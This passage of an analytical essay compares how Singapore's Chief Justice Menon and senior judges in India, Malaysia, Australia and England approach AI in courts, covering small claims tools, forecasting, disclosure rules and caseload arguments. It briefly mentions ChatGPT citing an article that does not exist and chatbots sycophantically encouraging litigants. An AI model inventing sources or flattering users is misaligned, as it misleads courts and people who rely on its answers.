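The two cases do not settle whether a compulsory declaration of AI use would help, though. The lawyers before Mohan never established whether anyone had used AI. One of them blamed a paralegal who had left his firm and did not answer his messages. A compulsory declaration would have made him ask her before filing. But he said he had told his staff not to use AI, so he might have declared in good faith that nobody had. An existing rule would also have exposed the problem in both cases if the lawyers had followed it.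 They had to file a copy of every case they cited, but they did not file copies of the invented ones.

A narrower duty would avoid most of Menon's objections. In New Delhi, he had himself cited American orders that make lawyers certify that a human has checked any AI output as an example of what courts can do. Singapore could ask everyone to certify that they have looked up each case they cite, whether or not they used AI. This rule would not go out of date, and the court could enforce it because anyone can check whether a case exists.

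### Red, amber and green

In the May 2026 interview reported by The Star, Menon said the courts' own use of AI follows a traffic light model. Red covers uses the courts are not considering, such as deciding cases. Amber covers uses they are cautiously evaluating, such as helping self-represented people present their arguments more clearly and with more structure. Green includes translating and summarising documents for the Small Claims Tribunals.

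Others describe the colours a little differently. Tan Ken Hwee, a courts official whose views appear in Thomson Reuters' *AI in the judiciary*, proposed red for certain tools that give a number, yellow for help with drafting, and green for summaries, transcription and evidence review. The Cyberjustice Laboratory's *Navigating AI in the Courts* defines the zones by risk, rating summaries as low risk and public chatbots as medium risk.

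Menon's version sorts uses of AI by how far the courts have adopted them, while the other version sorts them by how much harm they could do. The two should match if the courts adopt only safe uses, but adoption does not make a use safe. Tan places evidence review in the green category, though it is close to the fact-finding that Menon wants to leave to humans.

### The Small Claims Tribunals

Singapore's courts have given the public more access to AI in the tribunals than anywhere else. Both sides there must represent themselves because the rules bar lawyers to keep costs down. The AI project began in May 2023, when Menon and a colleague met the founder of Harvey, a legal AI company, for coffee in New York. They signed an agreement three months later, and Harvey works on the project without charge.

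The first tool, introduced between late 2024 and March 2025, translates court documents on demand into Singapore's other official languages, Chinese, Malay and Tamil. In the last quarter of 2025, the courts gave tribunal magistrates a second tool, which summarises case documents. According to Mothership's *Making small claims at S'pore State Courts* (2025), parties gained access to a summary tool on 2 December. It is meant to help them understand the main issues, arguments and evidence before the hearing.

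In his paper for the Korean conference, Menon looks forward to AI that guides people in drafting claims and defences, gathering evidence and preparing submissions, and that might suggest a settlement. In January 2026 he said the courts would explore further areas for the collaboration, but he didn't name a new tool. On 21 May 2026 Xu still described the project as translation and summaries, and the next day Menon placed help with structuring arguments in the amber category. The evidence from the first five months of 2026 therefore suggests that the courts had wider plans but had not yet added a third tool.

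### Can the courts forecast a result?

A suggested settlement usually rests on a prediction of who would win. In the Korean paper, Menon wrote that AI "may even, in time" give reasonable predictions in certain types of case, so that people could decide whether to sue or settle. He thought this suited simple matters with recurring facts or little need for value judgments. In November 2025 he could easily imagine non-binding AI assessments, but in May 2026 he put predictions in the red zone.

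The courts already offer a forecasting tool, the Motor Accident Claims Online simulator. It grew out of a printed guide with drawings of typical collisions and the likely division of blame for each. A driver enters details such as the types of vehicle and how the accident happened, and the simulator estimates each side's share of the fault and the likely compensation. It is free and anonymous. Menon stresses that it contains no predictive AI. It follows fixed rules of the form "if A, then B", so the same answers always produce the same result. In 2025 he described a planned tool for suggesting maintenance payments that also used fixed decision trees.

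These positions can be reconciled because the 2025 remarks concern what AI might do one day, while red describes what the courts are not considering now. The simulator falls outside the restriction if "predictions" means predictions by AI. There is good reason to treat it differently, because an expert can read a fixed rule, compare it with decided cases and correct it. It is also unclear from the newspaper's report who would receive the predictions. If Menon meant forecasts given to judges, such as risk scores, a forecast that helps two drivers settle would raise a different question.

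Still, his emphasis changed. In 2025 he presented forecasts as a possible benefit to people without lawyers, but six months after the November lecture he said the courts were not considering using AI for forecasts or judicial decision-making. The report does not give his reason.

Fixed rules also do not remove every risk. Automation bias may lead a driver to accept the simulator's figure because it comes from an official source, even though the questions missed an unusual feature of her accident. Horizon showed how much damage ordinary software can do when people trust it too much. Keeping AI forecasts off the courts' website also doesn't stop people from asking a commercial chatbot whether they will win, and a sycophantic one may encourage them. A forecast that the courts had tested and shown with its error rate might be safer.

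### When a summary shapes the decision

The summaries for magistrates are in the green zone, and the magistrate still decides every claim. But a summary can influence the decision without predicting anything. Suppose a customer wants her money back for a faulty air conditioner, and the forty pages of messages include one in which the installer admits that he fitted the wrong part. If the summary leaves that message out, or mentions it after a long account of the customer's late payments, the magistrate may start the hearing with a mistaken view of the dispute, even if every sentence in the summary is true.

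If the summary leaves out a crucial message, the magistrate can find it by reading the originals, and the parties can raise it at the hearing. Both safeguards are weaker in small claims than elsewhere, because the summary is most useful to a magistrate with little time for the full file, and the customer has no lawyer to notice the omission. But a magistrate without a summary also skims and forgets, and a good summary could show her a message she would have missed. Which effect is larger depends on how magistrates use the tool. The courts could test this by giving some magistrates old files with summaries and others the same files without them, and comparing the results.

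In the meantime, the courts could show both parties the summary that the magistrate reads and ask them at the start of the hearing what it has left out. That would also fit Menon's demand that judges be able to explain a tool's part in a decision.

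## How other chief justices and senior judges answer

Senior judges in India, Malaysia, England and Australia agree with Menon that people should keep deciding cases for now. But they give different reasons, so different things would have to change before they accepted a machine deciding cases. A judge who thinks AI is not good enough may change his mind when it improves, while one who objects that the parties never agreed to it would drop that objection if they did.

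### Conscience and capability

Surya Kant, the Chief Justice of India, told a German judge in August 2026 that AI "may augment judicial reasoning, but it cannot substitute judicial conscience", according to The New Indian Express' *AI can augment reasoning but cannot substitute judicial conscience* (2026). B. R. Gavai, who held the office in 2025, had taken much the same view in a London lecture. The Tribune's *Tech must complement, not replace, human mind in judicial decision-making* reports that he called discretion, empathy and judicial interpretation irreplaceable.

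The Chief Justice of Malaysia, Wan Ahmad Farid, told a conference in April 2026 that technology cannot weigh compassion or exercise conscience. The Star's *CJ* summarises his position as AI having no place on the Bench, but his quoted words are milder: technology must remain "an aid – not a substitute". Menon would agree with that. Both men also worry that lawyers who rely on AI will lose the skills they need to work without it.

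Conscience could mean the ability to recognise what is right, or it could mean feeling bound by a duty and having to live with the result. A model might come to match judges in the first sense. The second is close to Menon's concern with dignity and responsibility, and a machine would not meet it just by giving better answers. Taken at face value, the argument from conscience also covers more cases than Menon's, because even a dispute over a repair bill calls for conscience. Menon is more permissive in principle, because he has described simple civil cases in which he might accept an algorithm's result. But the other two were speaking generally and may not have had such cases in mind.

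Richard Niall, the Chief Justice of the Australian state of Victoria, said in a September 2025 lecture that fact-finding should stay with humans "regardless of the capability of AI" (Supreme Court of Victoria, 2025). He doubted that people would ever feel comfortable letting a machine judge whether a witness was lying, even if it could do so more accurately than a person. He said his current view was that humans should also exercise judicial discretion, such as in choosing a sentence, and write the reasons for decisions.

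His court's rules have moved in the same direction. The court's earlier guidelines, quoted in the Victorian Law Reform Commission's *Judicial officer guidelines to support the safe use of AI*, stated that AI was "not presently used" for decisions because it "does not engage in a reasoning process". The Supreme Court of Victoria's guidelines of 14 May 2026 forbid judges to use generative AI for judicial decision-making. They do not repeat the earlier reason, so a model that reasons well would not undermine the rule.

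Niall is therefore firmer than Menon about trials, but perhaps not about small disputes. He can foresee AI helping with low-value claims that reach the courts in large numbers, and he mentions Singapore's work in its Small Claims Tribunals.

John Roberts, the Chief Justice of the United States, predicted in his year-end report for 2023 that human judges would be around for a while. He made the prediction a year after ChatGPT was released, so it is too old to be a good guide to what American judges think now.

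### Consent as a ground for AI decisions

Sir Geoffrey Vos, who as Master of the Rolls heads civil justice in England and Wales, expects much more change. In *The implications of the development of artificial intelligence on the judiciary*, a lecture he gave in Sydney in August, Vos (2026) told judges and lawyers that they have no choice but to embrace AI. He also thinks AI will inevitably decide cases in some fields and places, but he opposes courts imposing a machine's decision on people who have not given their fully informed consent.

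Vos's legal reason is Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which guarantees a hearing by "an independent and impartial tribunal". He thinks an AI system can probably never be one, though he acknowledges that some disagree. He had given a more general reason in Edinburgh in April. Vos (2026) argued in *Artificial Intelligence and the Judiciary* that a government may use AI to work out someone's pension, but a court's final decision is that person's last chance to challenge the result. He therefore wants a careful debate and new legislation before courts offer any machine decisions.

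Vos points out that people already accept some decisions by machine. The online marketplace eBay handles 60 million disputes a year, 90% of them reportedly without human intervention. That shows people will tolerate automated decisions about purchases, but not that they would accept them about an injury or a home. A closer example is the AI arbitrator that the American Arbitration Association announced in December 2025 for small construction disputes. It works from documents alone and drafts the award, which a human arbitrator then reviews. Vos sees no objection in principle if competent commercial parties agree to this.

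In Paris in 2023, Menon suggested a different safeguard for simple maintenance cases: letting either party ask a human judge to validate the algorithm's result. The two proposals differ most when someone does nothing. If a father ignored the court's letters about maintenance, the algorithm's figure would stand under Menon's suggestion, but Vos's rule would require a human judge to decide, because the father had never agreed to anything else. Menon's version would clear more cases but give less protection to people who don't understand what they are losing. The two judges disagree in principle about who should have to act, but this has no practical effect in Singapore at present, since Menon now lists deciding cases among the uses of AI his courts are not considering.

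Consent has problems of its own. A defendant who owes money often gains from delay, so he has a good reason to refuse a quick decision, and if he does, the creditor who most needs one can't get it. A claimant may also agree only to avoid a long wait. Vos expects people to choose a decision in minutes, at little or no cost, over waiting months or years for a judge, but that choice shows little about whether they trust the machine. For consent to be good evidence of trust, the human alternative has to be reasonably quick and affordable too. According to New Law Journal's *Sir Geoffrey Vos on justice in the machine age* (2026), Vos included the question of when people should be able to consent among several "knotty, even existential, questions".

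Vos's concern about public trust also differs from that of Menon, who fears that courts will lose it if people think a machine is deciding. Vos fears that judges who resist useful technology will look protectionist, and he believes, without citing a survey, that younger people are less hostile to machine decisions than older lawyers are.

Niall (2026), in *Remarks of the Honourable Chief Justice Richard Niall*, cites some evidence on the other side, a 2025 poll about American state courts by the National Center for State Courts. In the poll, 51% agreed that AI would hurt the courts by increasing the risk of mistakes and making decisions harder to trust, 31% thought it would make the courts more efficient, and 18% did not know. Unlike the Singapore surveys, this poll covered AI, but the first statement combines two worries, and the question does not separate AI that transcribes a hearing from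 AI that decides the case. The overall figures also can't show whether Vos is right about the young. Niall expects similar mistrust in Victoria, which is plausible but is his guess.

### What judges may use AI for

Courts in two Australian states, New South Wales and Victoria, agree that humans should decide cases but differ widely on how judges may use AI. Andrew Bell, the Chief Justice of New South Wales, signed the *Guidelines for New South Wales Judges* in November 2024. Under these guidelines, judges should not use generative AI to formulate their reasons, analyse evidence for a judgment or even proofread a draft. Victoria's 2026 guidelines allow judges to use AI for proofreading, summaries, chronologies and help with legal research, provided that they use tools the court has approved and still read or listen to the evidence themselves.

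New South Wales and Victoria share a common law tradition, so legal principle is unlikely to explain why Victoria lets judges use AI to proofread a paragraph and New South Wales does not. Timing may be part of the explanation, since Victoria wrote its rules eighteen months later. Temperament probably matters as well. Bell told Lawyers Weekly, in *Not a substitute*, that he saw "a potential slippery slope" and preferred "to err on the conservative side". By September 2025 some of his concerns had grown. Neilson (2025), in *Chief Justice not ready to scrap restrictive GenAI rule*, recounts that a colleague had asked ChatGPT how people saw Bell. ChatGPT answered "conservative" and, when the colleague asked for a source, cited an article that did not exist.

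Menon's approach is closer to Victoria's than to that of New South Wales, because his courts already give small claims magistrates AI summaries. Victoria's trials offer some support for doing so. Niall reported in May 2026 that AI had been more useful for specific tasks and for material the user already knew, and that the court was avoiding tasks that took a lot of checking. These are early impressions without figures, and they support AI summaries more for a judge returning to a file she has read than for a magistrate opening one for the first time.

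Other Australian rules are stricter. The president of the federal Administrative Review Tribunal describes its code for non-judicial members in *President's speech Australian perspective AI and judging*. The code forbids them to ask generative AI for guidance on the outcome or for feedback on any part of their reasons. They therefore cannot ask it to look for gaps in a draft, even though doing so might improve the decision.

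In England and Wales, the official guidance tells judges to check AI output before relying on it and to keep private information out of public chatbots. Vos doubts that checking will be enough. AI can produce advice much faster than a judge can examine it, and he thinks a judge with 1,000 machine recommendations in front of her would come under pressure to approve them. He says the problem he finds most difficult is drawing the line between a decision that AI assists and one that it makes.

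Dame Victoria Sharp, then one of the most senior judges in England, distinguished assistance from influence in *Without Fear or Favour*, a lecture she gave in June shortly before retiring. Sharp (2026) warned that a model may offer "an attractive formulation which subtly narrows the judge's own analysis". Even a correct formulation can do this. A judge who reads that a case "turns on" whether a tenant gave notice may stop considering whether the landlord had waived the need for it.

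The same concern led her to stress a risk to judicial independence more than Menon has. Courts might come to depend on a few commercial systems that suppliers update without the courts noticing. She calls this "system capture" and expects it to happen gradually, first through standard prompts and summaries, then through standard risk scores, until outcomes become standard too. A ministry that buys the software might also build its own priorities into it without meaning any harm.

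Her warning applies to Singapore, where the courts rely on Harvey, an American company, for their small claims tools. They also worked with the Government Technology Agency to develop Pair Search, which finds and summarises case law. Neither arrangement is evidence that anyone has interfered with a judgment. Menon gave a partial answer in his November 2025 lecture when he argued that judges must lead court reform rather than leave it to "a bureaucracy of non-judges". Judges who help to design a system know better what it should do, but they may still not notice when a supplier changes the underlying model. A court could guard against that by running the same set of old cases through the system after every update.

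The table compares the main positions.

| | Could a machine decide? | Main reason for human judges | AI help for judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menon (Singapore) | Perhaps in simple civil cases, but not now | Public trust and the parties' dignity | Summaries and translation in small claims |
| Vos (England and Wales) | Yes, with informed consent and new legislation | The right to an independent tribunal | Broad use, if the judge checks the output |
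| Niall (Victoria) | No, though AI may help with small claims | The inherent value of human judging | Summaries, chronologies, research, proofreading |
| Bell (New South Wales) | No | The human element in justice | Some research, but no work on evidence or reasons |
| Surya Kant (India) | No | Conscience | Research and translation |
| Wan Ahmad Farid (Malaysia) | No | Conscience and compassion | Technology as an aid |

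### Whether court users must disclose AI

Singapore requires people to disclose their use of AI only when the court asks. Several other courts require more disclosure, mainly about evidence. A New South Wales practice note requires a witness statement to contain a declaration that nobody used generative AI to produce it, as Practice Source's *Australia* explains. The note allows AI for chronologies, indexes and summaries of documents, according to Mondaq's *NSW Supreme Court's new rules for AI in legal practice*. Bell's guidelines also let judges ask anyone to disclose AI use in written arguments. In November 2025 he opened a review of the practice note. The NSW Bar Association's *Use of Generative AI* (2025) links the review to the rapid development of the technology.

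The Federal Court of Australia has chosen a middle course, with a practice note that expects people to disclose AI use in certain situations. According to Australasian Lawyer's *Federal Court says it may compel disclosure of genAI use*, these include using AI to analyse material that a witness relies on, or to create images or video for the court. Policai's *Federal Court GPN-AI practice note* says the person must state at the start of the document where and how they used it. England may be moving the same way. *UK judge instructs expert witnesses to be transparent about AI use* (So, 2026) reports a judge's instruction that follows a recommendation by the Civil Justice Council, an advisory body.

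Courts have good reason to treat evidence differently from legal argument, because nobody can check a witness's memory the way they can look up a case. If a chatbot changes "I think the van was moving" to "the van was moving at speed", the judge may never find out. Singapore lets people use AI for the first draft of a witness statement, so Menon's courts are more permissive than those in New South Wales about witness evidence, where disclosure would be most useful.

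Menon's objection that courts cannot reliably detect AI applies to the New South Wales rule too, since a dishonest witness will sign the declaration anyway. But an honest witness will consider whether the words are still hers, and a lawyer who prepares the statement has to ask her. In the United States, some judges have made their own orders on AI, including the certification orders Menon cited in New Delhi.

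Menon, Bell and Niall all hold people responsible for what they file. They disagree about whether a declaration adds anything, which is mostly a practical question. The answer could reasonably depend on local conditions, such as how many people appear without a lawyer and how often false material gets through.

### Shenzhen and the argument from caseload

Menon's most permissive remarks about judges' own use of AI concern a system at the Shenzhen Intermediate People's Court, which had been running as a pilot for some months when he saw it in November 2025. The court developed it in stages. At each stage, the judges defined a part of their task, and 10 to 12 engineers and technologists built something to perform it. The judges then approved the result or asked for changes, and the two groups repeated this until they were satisfied.

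The finished system draws on a closed bank of materials. It gives the judge the facts, the issues, the prevailing legal reasoning and possible ways to resolve the case. Menon had heard that China expected to integrate the system into its national courts by the end of that month. He gave no error rate and did not say how often judges depart from the approaches it suggests. Without those figures, his praise is evidence that the system impressed an experienced visitor, but not that it decides cases well.

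Niall's lecture, given two months before Menon's visit, contains an argument against this kind of design. He thinks it wrong to treat the steps of judging as separate tasks, because a judge who organises the evidence and drafts the background is already working out what she thinks. His own court allows AI summaries, so he does not object to every division of labour, but the Shenzhen system also identifies the issues and suggests ways to resolve them. Niall doubts that this suits a common law court, where the parties define the dispute and the judge does not go looking for a just answer of her own. That objection carries less weight in legal traditions where judges lead the inquiry, but his point about how judges think applies in any court.

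Menon defends the Shenzhen approach by pointing to its context. He said that courts with few cases have far less reason to use AI at scale, but that the caseloads of China and India call for a different approach. A judge with 1,000 cases a year and 1,800 working hours, for example, has an average of 108 minutes per case, including the hearing and the judgment. If software saves her 40 minutes of preparation per case, she could spend that time listening to the parties. But the court could instead give her almost 600 more cases, and then each party would get no more of her attention than before.

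It is not obvious how this fits Menon's case for human judging. A defendant in Shenzhen has the same dignity as one in Singapore, and a heavy caseload does not change what he is owed. The two positions are consistent only if courts must weigh human attention against other goods, above all a decision within a reasonable time. Menon seems to accept this, at least for the simple disputes that he thinks make up most of the justice gap. The argument from caseload is strong for those disputes but much weaker for serious criminal charges, where his own reasons for human judging are strongest. He did not say that the Shenzhen system handles only simple cases.

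The English judges are warier of this argument, even though Vos is otherwise more willing than Menon to let machines decide. In Edinburgh he warned that courts with many cases may adopt machine decisions without properly considering whether they suit the type of case. Sharp faced a backlog in England and Wales, where the Crown Court, which tries serious crime, had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as in 2019. She thought it would be irresponsible not to use AI for tasks such as scheduling, transcription and disclosure review, but she feared that governments would offer it in place of the judges, courtrooms and legal aid that the system needs. A caseload depends partly on what a state spends, so a government that relies on Menon's argument should first have to show that it could not reasonably hire more judges.

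India, one of his two examples, has so far set tighter limits. Its courts use AI for legal research, for translating judgments into 16 languages and for answering the public's questions about procedures and the progress of cases. Draft rules from the Supreme Court's AI committee would also allow its use for scheduling and transcription. But they would bar AI from assessing whether a witness is credible or whether a defendant is likely to flee, reoffend or qualify for bail. The plans also include a permanent body to supervise AI in the courts. These limits leave room for AI to help with the backlog of tens of millions of cases, especially civil ones. They also show that a chief justice facing such a backlog can still believe that only a person should answer some questions.
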